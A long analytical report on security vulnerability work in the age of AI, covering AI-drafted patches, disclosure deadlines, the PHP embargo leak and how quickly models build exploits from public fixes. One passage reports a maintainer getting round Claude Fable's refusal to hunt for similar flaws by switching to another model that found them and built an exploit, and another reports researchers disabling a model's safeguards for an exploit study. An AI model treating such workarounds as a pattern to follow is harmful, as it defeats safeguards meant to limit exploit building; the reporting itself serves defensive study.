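The 26% may not hold for AI patches in general. Thousands of patches make it a precise average for the six flaws tested, but six is a small sample, and results varied widely among them. 1Password also notes feedback that its cost limits and default settings may have limited the models' performance. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the study has no human baseline, and that the first human fix was also defective in the two codebases where anyone could check. The post's tone is overheated and two cases prove little, but the missing baseline is a real weakness. The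 older figure of about 7% incomplete human fixes can't serve as that baseline, because it covers finished fixes for all sorts of flaws, while 1Password counted raw drafts for hard ones.

### Results in real projects

In its first week, Patch the Planet submitted 64 code changes to 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37 of them. Many had nothing to do with a particular vulnerability. Trail of Bits also added tests, automatic security scans and features that maintainers had been meaning to write.

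By early November Trail of Bits had written patches for 679 of the program's 2,055 issues, only about a third, even though the program was set up to supply fixes. Maintainers had merged 472 of those patches. Lbath and colleagues put the merged share at 69%, but this isn't quite an acceptance rate, because the other 207 patches await a decision and the program's public tally has no category for patches that maintainers refused.

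Trail of Bits has also checked how its merged patches turned out, which few others have done. By October 21 it had reviewed more than 130 merged changes by its engineers and confirmed 21 regressions, where a patch broke something that used to work. Sixteen affected the software's behavior, four affected building or testing it, and one made it slower. None weakened a security protection. The agent that searched for regressions produced 58 candidates in that run, so engineers dismissed nearly two false alarms for each real regression. The new tool produced 25% fewer false alarms than a plain request to review the change, but left some known regressions unconfirmed.

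Google and OpenAI have published less. Lbath and colleagues report that CodeMender, Google's repair agent, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, but they don't give the total number of patches it tried. They also cite OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair pipeline for selected partners, where users had rolled back 0.53% of the fixes by September 2026. That rate is very low, but people roll back a fix when it visibly breaks something. They would have no reason to remove a patch like the row check in the image library, because it would break nothing. In July Google announced 1,072 security fixes in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. AppSec Santa points out that Google gave no figure for regressions or reverted patches.

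Lbath and colleagues rate the Defense Factory's patches as expert-level and those of public models as lower but still useful. They found much less evidence about whether models can check patches, and most of it comes from the companies that built the systems. In one benchmark, a model's verdict on a patch agreed with a careful human reading 85% of the time. Suppose 100 patches pass their tests, 80 of them are correct, and the model judges correct and incorrect patches with the same 85% accuracy. It would accept 68 correct patches and three incorrect ones, so about 96% of the accepted patches would be correct, but it would also reject 12 correct ones. In practice it may do worse, because a model that misunderstood the flaw when it wrote the patch may misunderstand it again when it checks the patch.

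### Why the results differ

| Source | Flaws | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | Planted in real projects | Patched, of those found | 68% |
| Team Atlanta, February 2026 models | 63 crashes from the challenge | Correct on expert reading | 57–71% |
| Al-Maamari, 2026 | 64 known Java flaws | Passed all tests | 24.8% |
| 1Password, August 2026 | Six recent, complex flaws | Flaw closed, nothing else broken | 26.0% |
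| Patch the Planet, October 2026 | Real projects | Regressions in merged patches | 21 in over 130 |
| Defense Factory, September 2026 | Partners' software | Fixes rolled back | 0.53% |

GPT-5.5 was one of the two models in 1Password's study, yet it and a newer OpenAI model fixed between 81% and 84% of the flaws in a benchmark of real CVEs that Lbath and colleagues cite. The choice of flaws probably explains much of the difference. 1Password deliberately picked flaws with complicated fixes and put misleading advice in some prompts. The benchmark's flaws may also be old enough for a model to have seen the official fixes.

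How patches are judged also affects which tool looks better. Ramachandran and colleagues describe a comparison of Kumushi, a research system for repairing code, and OpenAI's Codex on 178 flaws. Automatic checks found no significant difference between their patches, but experts preferred Kumushi's 63.6% of the time, because many of Codex's only guarded the spot where the program crashed. A study that relies on tests alone will miss this kind of mistake.

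1Password counted every draft patch, while Trail of Bits counted only those that had passed review by both its own engineers and a maintainer. They also counted different mistakes. Incomplete fixes were 1Password's most common failure, but Trail of Bits does not class them as regressions. The closest comparison is damage to other behavior. Of the 1Password patches that closed the flaw without adding another, 44% altered something else, whereas at most about 16% of Trail of Bits' merged patches caused a regression. The projects differ, but one would expect this gap if reviewers catch many of the bad drafts.

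A model's patch for a complicated flaw is a cheap first draft. At 1Password's average prices of $2.11 and $2.81 per attempt and a clean rate of 26%, a clean patch costs roughly $8 to $11 to generate. But the model also generates about three bad patches for each clean one, and someone who knows the code has to tell them apart. Anthropic advised 1Password to check patches by running the software instead of only reading the code, and to keep experts as the final reviewers for now.

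### Who writes the fix and who answers for it

A maintainer who has the time should usually write the fix, because they know what the code is supposed to do. When Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. But maintainers make mistakes too. According to flyingpenguin, the maintainers of the freenginx web server replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which let a client crash the server.

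Many maintainers don't have the time, and Wolf and Cochran, writing about Microsoft's MDASH pilot, argue that such people need fixes more than they need further reports. But an attached patch also takes time to review. If the maintainer would need *w* hours to write a fix, needs *r* hours to review the attached one, and has a chance *p* of finding it unusable and starting over, the patch saves time only when

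*r* < (1 − *p*) · *w*

If a maintainer could write a fix in two hours and one patch in five is unusable, reviewing a patch instead saves time on average only if the review takes less than about an hour and a half. If three patches in four are unusable, as in 1Password's study, the review has to take less than half an hour. The real limits are lower, because some bad patches get past review and need a second release.

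The formula also suggests which flaws finders should write patches for. At curl, fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, so *w* is small and a patch saves little time. A patch that spans five files could save a maintainer days, but models are most likely to get these fixes wrong. Finders should therefore spend their own experts' time on long, difficult fixes, while a clear report may be enough for short ones.

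A finder can also make a patch quicker to review. For the image library, it could include a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards, with the swapped dimensions as a second case. It could also list the other places it searched for the same multiplication and the older versions that need the fix. Projects can help by writing down how they want patches done. Trail of Bits recommends a file called PATCHING_GUIDELINES.md, and its engineers wrote similar instructions for GPAC, a multimedia project. It quotes one maintainer who said its patches needed only minor tweaks. The firm chose which comments to publish, but its engineers had at least studied the projects before sending anything.

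The maintainer decides whether to merge a patch, no matter who drafted it, and will hear from users if it breaks something, so the finder should share that burden. Unless the project has asked for raw output, a named person at the finder should read and run the patch before it goes out. That person should also stay available to repair any damage. Trail of Bits set a good example by checking its own merged patches for regressions. If nobody at the finder will vouch for a patch, the finder should send the report without one, because a wrong patch can mislead the maintainer about the cause of the vulnerability. The suggested patch that would have created a vulnerability in curl did no harm because the maintainers knew their code well enough to see the mistake. A volunteer who had just taken over an abandoned library might have merged it.

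## How long a flaw stays secret

While a maintainer writes and tests a fix, the finder keeps the flaw secret, but usually only until a deadline, which has commonly been 90 days. In November 2026, two of the most active finders shortened their deadlines, Google's Project Zero on November 13 and Anthropic on November 16. Both said the main reason was that AI models make it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw while it is still secret.

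### The deadlines compared

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced Project Zero's new rules, which replace those in its *90+30 policy*. The table compares them with Anthropic's rules and those of OpenAI, which has no fixed deadline. It gives only the basic deadline for the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from independent researchers and has long allowed 120 days.

| Finder and dates | Deadline after the private report | Extension | If attackers are using the flaw | Full technical details |
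|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before January 1, 2027 | 90 days | 14 days | 7 days, plus up to 7 | 45 days after a patch |
| Anthropic, reports from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high and critical, 45 for others | 14 days | 7 days, plus up to 7 | 30 days after a patch |
| Project Zero, until November 12, 2026 | 90 days | 14 days | 7 days, plus up to 3 | 30 days after a patch that met the deadline |
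| Silvanovich (Project Zero), from November 13, 2026 | 90 days | None | 7 days | At the deadline |
| The same, from February 2, 2027 | 60 days | None | 7 days | At the deadline |
| The same, from January 3, 2028 | 30 days | None | 7 days | At the deadline |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, since September 22, 2025 | None | Not needed | May publish | No set wait |

The rules give users different amounts of time to install a fix before the full details come out. Suppose a finder reports the oversized-picture flaw in the image library as high severity, and the volunteer releases a fix on day 20. Under Anthropic's 2027 rules, the company can announce the flaw that day but generally holds back the full details until day 50. Under Project Zero's current rule, everything comes out on day 90, so users have 70 days to update. If the fix takes 50 days, Anthropic would normally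 publish before users had a patch, on day 30, or on day 44 if it grants the extension. Project Zero's 60-day rule would leave users ten days to install the fix.

Anthropic grants its extension only to a maintainer who asks for it and is making progress. Silvanovich says Project Zero dropped extensions partly because of volume. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it used to find a few a year, and it had to negotiate with vendors over each extension and whether each flaw was fixed. It still tracks fixes, but they no longer affect the disclosure date. The team also dropped the 30-day wait after a patch because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

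Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline for publishing it. Anthropic gives maintainers less time for serious flaws but usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating when it differs from its own, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium can gain 15 days. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm an attacker can do with a flaw but not how likely the attacker is to find it. That is nearly right, though attackers probably search hardest where they expect serious flaws. Greater severity increases the harm from both publishing too early and waiting too long, so severity alone doesn't favor a short deadline. It is much more useful for deciding which flaw the maintainer should fix first.

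If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will try an outside coordinator after 15 days under the new rules, down from 30, and will publish when the normal deadline runs out. OpenAI may publish, or inform bodies such as CERTs, if it cannot reach the maintainer or thinks the maintainer has not acted diligently.

OpenAI's June 2025 policy left disclosure timelines open because the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that would take longer to resolve. Project Zero and Anthropic have since concluded from the same growth in discovery that there is less time. Both can be true, because a fix may need more time even as secrecy becomes less reliable.

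### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

The earlier figure of a 1.4% chance of rediscovery in 90 days used RAND's yearly rate. For any yearly rate *r*, spread evenly over time, the chance within *t* days is

P = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365)

The table compares RAND's rate with two assumed ones, 50% and 90%.

| Yearly rediscovery | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
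| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 50% (assumed) | 5.5% | 10.8% | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| 90% (assumed) | 17.2% | 31.5% | 43.3% | 53.1% |

Cutting the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 avoids rediscovery for about one flaw in a hundred at RAND's rediscovery rate, and for about one in ten at a rate of 50%.

Nobody yet knows which row is closest to the truth. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase it reported in November. About 30% of Akrites' reports are duplicates, but turning that share into a yearly rate requires knowing how far apart the matching reports were. Duplicate counts also omit anyone who finds a flaw and doesn't report it, including attackers. A large recipient of reports, such as Akrites or the Linux kernel, could measure the rate among finders who report flaws by recording the date of every report, including repeats, and publishing the share of flaws that a second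 party reports within 30, 60 and 90 days.

The chance that someone finds a given flaw is unlikely to be the same every day. When a company releases a stronger model, many people probably point it at the same popular projects in the same week. Several of them could then find an easy flaw within days, while an obscure one could stay secret for years. An average rate would be too low for the easy flaw and too high for the obscure one.

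### Whether shorter deadlines speed up fixes

Deadlines are meant to make maintainers fix flaws faster, and Project Zero has the longest published record of whether they do. According to the team's FAQ (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025), its researchers had used coordinated disclosure without deadlines for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. After the team introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster in a seven-year comparison, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

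In February 2015, the team introduced a 14-day extension to its 90-day deadline. From then to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. It made exceptions for only ten flaws or groups of flaws in its history, so vendors had good reason to take the deadline seriously.

This is fairly strong evidence that large companies can meet a 90-day deadline. It is weaker evidence that the deadline caused the improvement, because there was no comparison group and many of these companies may have been improving their security anyway. Project Zero also acknowledged that some vendors had put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline. To that extent, faster fixes for the flaws Project Zero reported meant slower fixes for other flaws. Vendors raised the same worry in 2026, when Project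 Zero asked for comments on its new policy. They also warned that a vendor that thought it couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in steps partly to avoid that.

If Project Zero had granted no extensions and vendors had worked at the same speed, it would have published 298 of the 1,927 flaws before a fix, or 15.5% instead of 3.1%. The share would probably have been lower than 15.5%, because vendors would have had more reason to hurry if they couldn't get two more weeks.

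Project Zero already tried a fixed 90-day rule in 2020, hoping that vendors would ship fixes early enough for users to install them before the details came out. *Google project zero 30 day grace period security bugs*, from thevergetoday.pages.dev, quotes a later post by Tim Willis of Project Zero, who wrote that the team had not seen a significant shift in how long patches took. In 2021 the team therefore added 30 days for installing patches, which it has now removed. The new rule may work better because the deadline itself will soon shrink and vendors can use AI to write fixes, but the earlier trial is a reason for doubt.

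A rough calculation shows how many maintainers must speed up for a shorter deadline to help. Suppose that under a 90-day deadline, maintainers fix every flaw on day 90. Under a 30-day deadline, some manage it by day 30, and the rest still need until day 90 while the flaw is public. With λ = −ln(1 − *r*)/365, the average number of days for which a second finder knows a secret flaw before its fix on day *F* is

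D = *F* − (1 − e^(−λ*F*))/λ

At an assumed rediscovery rate of 50% a year, a flaw's average exposure (D) is 7.3 days if the maintainer fixes it on day 90 and 0.8 days if the maintainer fixes it on day 30. If the finder publishes the flaw on day 30 and the maintainer fixes it on day 90, the average rises to 60.8 days. A 30-day deadline therefore reduces average exposure only if maintainers fix at least 89% of flaws by day 30. The threshold is 99% at RAND's rediscovery rate and about 69% at a rate of 90% a year.

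The calculation assumes that anyone else who finds the flaw is an attacker, and that a single attacker is as dangerous as full publication. Both assumptions make short deadlines look better than they are. It also leaves out flaws that attackers already knew on the first day and users who protect themselves after reading an advisory, which makes short deadlines look worse. The thresholds are therefore only a guide, but they are high enough to suggest that a 30-day deadline will expose users of many volunteer projects unless the finder gives real help with the fix.

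Project Zero has argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws helps attackers little, because its reports usually covered one link in a chain of flaws, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way in. This argument is weaker when AI can write exploits cheaply and when many more unfixed flaws are published. Project Zero had published 95 unfixed flaws by July 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic had about 1,400 firm-reviewed reports with no known fix. Some of those flaws were recent or had been fixed without an announcement, but if Anthropic published even a tenth of the reports when their deadlines passed, it would exceed Project Zero's total.

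Anthropic has not enforced its existing deadline consistently. On November 16 it said it still had unpublished high- and critical-severity reports more than 90 days old, and gave their maintainers another 30 days before it would publish them. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Holding the reports back may well have protected users. But a maintainer who has seen one deadline pass without consequences has less reason to take the next one seriously, so how Anthropic handles these overdue reports will probably matter more than the wording of the new policy.

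### Treating AI-found flaws as already public

Some maintainers want much less secrecy than a 30-day deadline allows. The Linux kernel has a rule that AI-found bugs count as already public, so developers can discuss and fix them in the open. The reasoning is that an embargo has drawbacks and may achieve nothing if anyone with the same model can find the flaw.

Open-source developers debated this idea in the spring of 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list about vulnerabilities. On April 28 Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to give up embargoes for all such flaws. Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team replied the next day that several independent groups using language models had reported the same flaw while it was still under embargo. On May 20 Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed out that the maintainers of the kernel seemed to agree with Stanley, as did those of BIND, Unbound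 and PowerDNS, which help computers look up internet addresses.

Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, made the fullest case for refusing embargoes. The work of keeping a flaw private can delay the patch. In the image library, for example, the volunteer could not ask for reviewers on the public tracker or run the fix through public automated tests. A second report during the embargo shows that the flaw is easy to find, but the lack of one shows little, because an attacker who finds the flaw will not report it. Bachmeyer concluded that projects should fix flaws in public, which is faster.

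The replies came from the sales address of ROI AI (2026), a company that sells AI tools, and Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with a machine. Whoever wrote them argued reasonably that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and show attackers where to look. The writer had found that searching such reports for vulnerabilities was one of the most effective uses of a language model, and suggested that developers instead work on the fix in public without describing the flaw. ROI AI also doubted that duplicates were common, because nobody had called any of its dozen or so reports to one project a duplicate. Bachmeyer answered that many projects no longer reply to bad AI reports, so the lack of such a reply doesn't show that a report was new. Lang's account is better evidence because he handles the reports himself.

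The dispute turns on how likely it is that attackers already know the flaw. Suppose an embargo stretches a ten-day repair to 30 days. If the flaw starts out secret and the rediscovery rate is 50% a year, a second finder knows it for less than a day on average under the embargo, compared with ten days of exposure if the maintainer works in public. If attackers already know it, the embargo costs users 20 extra days. Working in public is better when the chance that attackers already know is greater than

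(10 − 0.84)/(30 − 0.84) ≈ 31%

A figure of 31% seems quite possible for a flaw that a public model finds in almost every run, but too high for one that took a restricted model hundreds of attempts. The kernel's rule covers both, so it is probably too strict for the hardest finds. But it is simple to apply, and it lets finders see what others have already reported, which matters to a project whose private list was full of duplicates. A maintainer also can't tell a hard find from an easy one without help. The finder could say in the report which model found the flaw, whether the public can use that model, and how many of its runs found the flaw.

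### The PHP embargo

Two critical flaws in PHP, which runs on roughly 70% of websites whose programming language is known, tested an embargo in the autumn of 2026. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces one of them to a security audit in 2024. PHP's developers knew of no way to take over a server with it, and every fix they considered had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions. The security team works by consensus and could not agree, so work on a fix stopped and restarted for months.

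The security firm Calif found a critical flaw in August 2026, and Wiz reported that flaw and a second one. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) says the later parties verified Calif's discovery. If so, the three reports within six weeks are weaker evidence of rediscovery, but OpenAI says Wiz made the discovery independently. Either way, one famous case can't give a general rate of rediscovery, because people hear about flaws that more than one party finds but rarely about the rest.

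PHP's maintainers had fixes ready about two months after the researchers showed how serious the flaws were. OpenAI coordinated the work, and companies including Wiz and Cloudflare prepared protections in advance. The release was planned for 2 p.m. GMT on October 21. The day before, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' CVE numbers and wrote that they allowed attackers to take over servers, in versions going back to PHP 5. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post got the release date and the severity score wrong, but watchTowr, a security firm, confirmed that the CVE numbers were real. The user later said they hadn't known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

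PHP's team confirmed the coming release and said it could move the date up if details became public or attacks appeared. European and British cybersecurity agencies told organizations to get ready, and the EU's agency suggested taking exposed applications off the public internet if they couldn't be patched immediately. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that watchTowr saw attempts to exploit both flaws on the day of the release.

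The embargo may also have failed earlier. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that these reports don't hold up. If the reports are right, the attackers either found the flaw themselves or learned of it from someone inside the embargo. A shorter deadline helps in both cases, but telling fewer people helps only against a leak.

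Chainguard shipped fixes to its own users before the embargo ended, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified this by citing the reports of exploitation. Barnes calls it the wrong decision. Even if the reports were true, pressing PHP's team to release the fixes to everyone would have been better, because a fixed package can reveal the flaw to attackers while most sites still have no patch.

A large embargo can easily leak even when everyone means well. If each of 30 organizations has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 26%. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. PHP had a good reason to include some outsiders, since Cloudflare and others could protect websites that would be slow to update. OpenAI has since used the case to draw up a five-stage plan that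 lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). That is sensible, because maintainers are responsible for the release and have no product that early access would help them sell.

A planned public notice might also have caused less panic than the leak. Project Zero has published such notices since July 2025, within a week of each report. For example, one line in its *Reporting transparency* shows that Project Zero reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. A notice like this gives attackers very little useful information. The forum post revealed much more, including what an attacker could achieve.

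The PHP case gives some support to both sides of the argument over deadlines. With no deadline and no known attack, the first flaw stayed unfixed for about two years, and a 90-day deadline in 2024 would probably have helped PHP's users. But a strict 30-day deadline in 2026 would have put them at serious risk. The fix was released between 51 and 81 days after the discovery, depending on the day in August, even though the people involved were well funded and working on one of the most important pieces of software on the internet. Under Anthropic's 2027 rules, the normal deadline for a flaw reported then would have run out at least three weeks before the fix, and the 14-day extension would not have covered the gap.

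### Choosing a deadline for one flaw

A finder and a maintainer could settle the timing of a single flaw like this:

1. Check for attacks. If there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, the finder tells the maintainer immediately and allows seven days, with a short extension only if a fix is already under way. Users need a workaround in the meantime, even a crude one.
2. Estimate how easily others could find it. If a public model finds the flaw in most runs, the maintainer should consider fixing it in the open. If it took a restricted model many attempts, an embargo is still worthwhile.
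3. Agree on a date in writing. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to reply quickly and promise only what they can keep. It also warns that GitHub's private advisories have no field for a disclosure date.
4. If the maintainer is silent for 15 days, ask a coordinator for help. If the maintainer replies that the problem is not a vulnerability, discuss it in public as an ordinary bug, as Project Zero does.
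5. Shorten the embargo if a second report arrives, and release the fix early if details leak. The maintainer should keep a release ready from the moment the fix passes its tests.
6. If the deadline arrives without a fix, extend it once for a maintainer who can name a release date. Otherwise publish the affected versions and a way to avoid the flaw first, and hold back the proof of concept for as long as that seems to help.

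Suppose a public model finds the image library's oversized-picture flaw in nine runs out of ten, but the volunteer hasn't been told of any other reports and wants to work privately. The finder offers to keep the flaw secret for 30 days. On day 25 the volunteer has a tested fix and plans to release it on day 40. Waiting the extra ten days adds little risk, because even at a rediscovery rate of 90% a year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time is about 6%. If another finder reports the same flaw on day 32, the volunteer should release the fix that day.

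Flaws in protocols and equipment need a different schedule. A mistake in an internet protocol may affect dozens of independent programs, and changing one but not the others can stop them from communicating. A water plant may be able to update its controllers only during a planned shutdown. Anthropic therefore agrees on a separate timeline for flaws that require a change to a specification and for software that is hard to deploy, such as software in critical infrastructure. When one mistake affects many projects, Anthropic tries to warn all of them before publishing. Silvanovich says that Project Zero will still make rare exceptions for hardware.

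The team's past exceptions show how long such work can take. It kept Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of processor flaws, secret for 216 days, and four flaws in Exynos phone modems secret for 136 to 174 days. The chance of someone else finding a given flaw within 216 days is about 3.4% at RAND's rediscovery rate, but about 34% at an assumed rate of 50% a year. At the higher rate, a finder could no longer count on seven months of secrecy while a manufacturer prepares a perfect fix.

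The finder and the manufacturer should divide the work into stages, each with its own deadline. Within the first 30 days, the manufacturer could look for a setting that turns off the vulnerable feature, or a network filter that blocks the attack. It could give operators that protection with a general notice that doesn't explain how the flaw works. The permanent repair can follow when the new specification is ready or the plant next shuts down. If the manufacturer misses the first deadline without a good reason, the finder should warn operators directly so they can at least disconnect the equipment.

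## Releasing fixes and getting them installed

In an open-source project, a fix often becomes public before users can install it. Suppose the volunteer adds the size check to the image library's public code on day 0. An attacker can work out the flaw from that change right away, but the volunteer doesn't release a new version until day 10. The Linux distributions take three more days to build and test their packages, so the web forum can install the fix on day 13. The photo app carries its own copy of the library, so its users have to wait for the app's next version on day 24, and some will put off that update for weeks.

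Firefox is close to the best case, because it downloads updates by itself and needs only a restart. Even so, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 19 days between the public code change and the release for the Firefox fixes it studied. By June 2026, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

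Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so attackers get their first clue about a vulnerability when the update comes out and they can compare the old and new programs. Companies then install the update gradually. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company machines, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of them and forces a restart only on day 11.

### How fast a fix becomes an exploit

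In a study published on June 8, 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how well models could build exploits from 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 fixes to the Windows kernel. Opus 4.8 was publicly available at the time, but the researchers turned off its safeguards.

| Fixes | Model | Proofs of concept | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in Firefox | Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
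| 18 in Firefox | Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| 21 in Windows | Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| 21 in Windows | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla had made the fix public 18 days before releasing the version that contained it. All eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, assuming the attempts ran in parallel. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and the 18 Windows proofs of concept cost about $2,200 in total.

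A real attack would take more work. The researchers tested Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to get past the rest of the browser's defenses. The Windows exploits give full control only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker also has to find targets and avoid detection. In public records, Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack. But if an exploit takes 12 hours, a median gap of 19 days leaves plenty of time for the other steps.

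Anthropic can restrict who uses Mythos Preview, but nobody can do that with GLM 5.3 now that people have downloaded it. The Chinese company Z.ai held back GLM 5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, GLM 5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to news.baeke.info (2026). On another test, ExploitGym, it completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. Z.ai doesn't seem to have published a test on newly released patches or a cost per exploit, so the $2,000 figure may not apply to GLM 5.3. Still, the results suggest that attackers can do much of the same work without access to a restricted model.

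### Whether a hint is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, thinks attackers may not even need to see the fix. In August 2026 he fixed a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml web library, that could let a visitor request files outside the folder a server is meant to share. Someone had found it with Claude Fable and reported it privately. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes asking Fable to look for similar problems in the same code. Fable refused, but another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found several, and his agent built an exploit for a test server in under a minute. He then published the proposed fix to get more reviewers. Within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving requests that attempted the same attack.

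He also cites an experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their CVE descriptions, and 7% without them. He concludes that a mailing-list question or an odd change in a forgotten branch could give an attacker's agent enough information to start from.

Automated scanners have sent requests like the ten-minute probes to web servers for decades. Comparing the probes with the site's earlier logs would show whether such requests had increased. A CVE description is also much more specific than a rumor. His own search is better evidence, because the model found related flaws after he told it only which code to examine and what kind of mistake to look for.

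Madhavapeddy would keep human triage but wants faster patching and releases, as InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) also reports. His example is Google, which sends small Chrome updates straight to users. OCaml's maintainers can't fully copy that because they don't control the machines that run their code. He also endorses a proposal to help maintainers repair weak old code before anyone attacks it, using AI models and other tools that verify the models' work.

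Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. Fox was writing for Red Hat, which distributes Linux and needs some warning before a fix is published so it can prepare its packages. A small project can meet both concerns by reviewing a serious fix privately with a few people, building the release in advance, and publishing the code change and the release within the same hour. The volunteer gives up public review before the release, but attackers no longer see the fix ten days before users can install it.

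### Advisories, CVE records and severity scores

The maintainer usually writes the advisory, and an organization authorized by the CVE program issues the CVE record. Large companies and some projects, including curl, issue their own records, and GitHub issues them for many smaller projects. The OCaml Security Team publishes advisories in its own database, which feeds Google's Open Source Vulnerability database (OSV), and also sends them to the CVE program. The issuer of a CVE record often includes a severity score, and others may add different scores.

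Software has trouble using a vulnerability record that lacks scores and a structured list of affected products. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, has long filled in these details when they were missing, but it can no longer do so for every record. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would prioritize flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order covers as critical. It still lists other flaws but doesn't promise to complete their records. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public in August how to modernize the database. *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026) gives the deadline for replies as October 13.

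CVE records also arrive late. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says his project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and over 40 in one month in the summer of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). About three-quarters of them pointed to something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so he releases fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in the list of changes.

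The delay matters most to people who rely on vulnerability scanners, which list the software on a machine and compare it with the public records. If the forum's Linux distribution offers the image library's fix on day 13 and the flaw's record appears on day 35, a forum operator who updates only after an alert leaves the server vulnerable for an extra 22 days. If the record never gets a structured product name, some scanners will find no match, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the server is safe.

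Even a complete vulnerability record may not match the software a company has installed. BaseFortify's *Make Sense of It All* (2026) explains that the NVD uses one format for product names, CVE records can use another, and companies' lists of installed software rarely use either. The NVD has begun to offer new "Affected Products" data, which may help. The photo app is even harder to match, because a scanner may recognize the app but miss the image library inside it. Scanners also commonly report flaws that have already been fixed. A Linux distribution may add the fix to an old version without changing the main version number, and a scanner that checks only that number will still report the flaw.

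An inflated score can also lead a maintainer to fix a harmless bug before a dangerous one because more people are asking about it. Górny (2026) describes this problem in *The next circle of security hell*, drawing on experience packaging software for the Gentoo Linux distribution. Whether a bug that only slows a program down is a vulnerability depends on how people use the program, but the bug may already have a CVE record with an absurdly high score. Scanners then flag it until someone changes the code, and users write in to complain.

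An operator with a few important programs should follow those programs' advisories directly rather than wait for a scanner. For other programs, a scanner that reads OSV and the distributions' own security data will miss fewer vulnerabilities than one that relies only on the NVD.

### Fixes missing from released versions

Users sometimes install the latest release and still don't get a security fix, because maintainers added it to the project's main code but never copied it to that release. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looked for such cases. He said in the podcast *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, November 2, 2026) that his search returned thousands of results, including serious flaws in popular projects. He did not say there how many he had confirmed individually, so the figure is best read as a sign that the problem is common.

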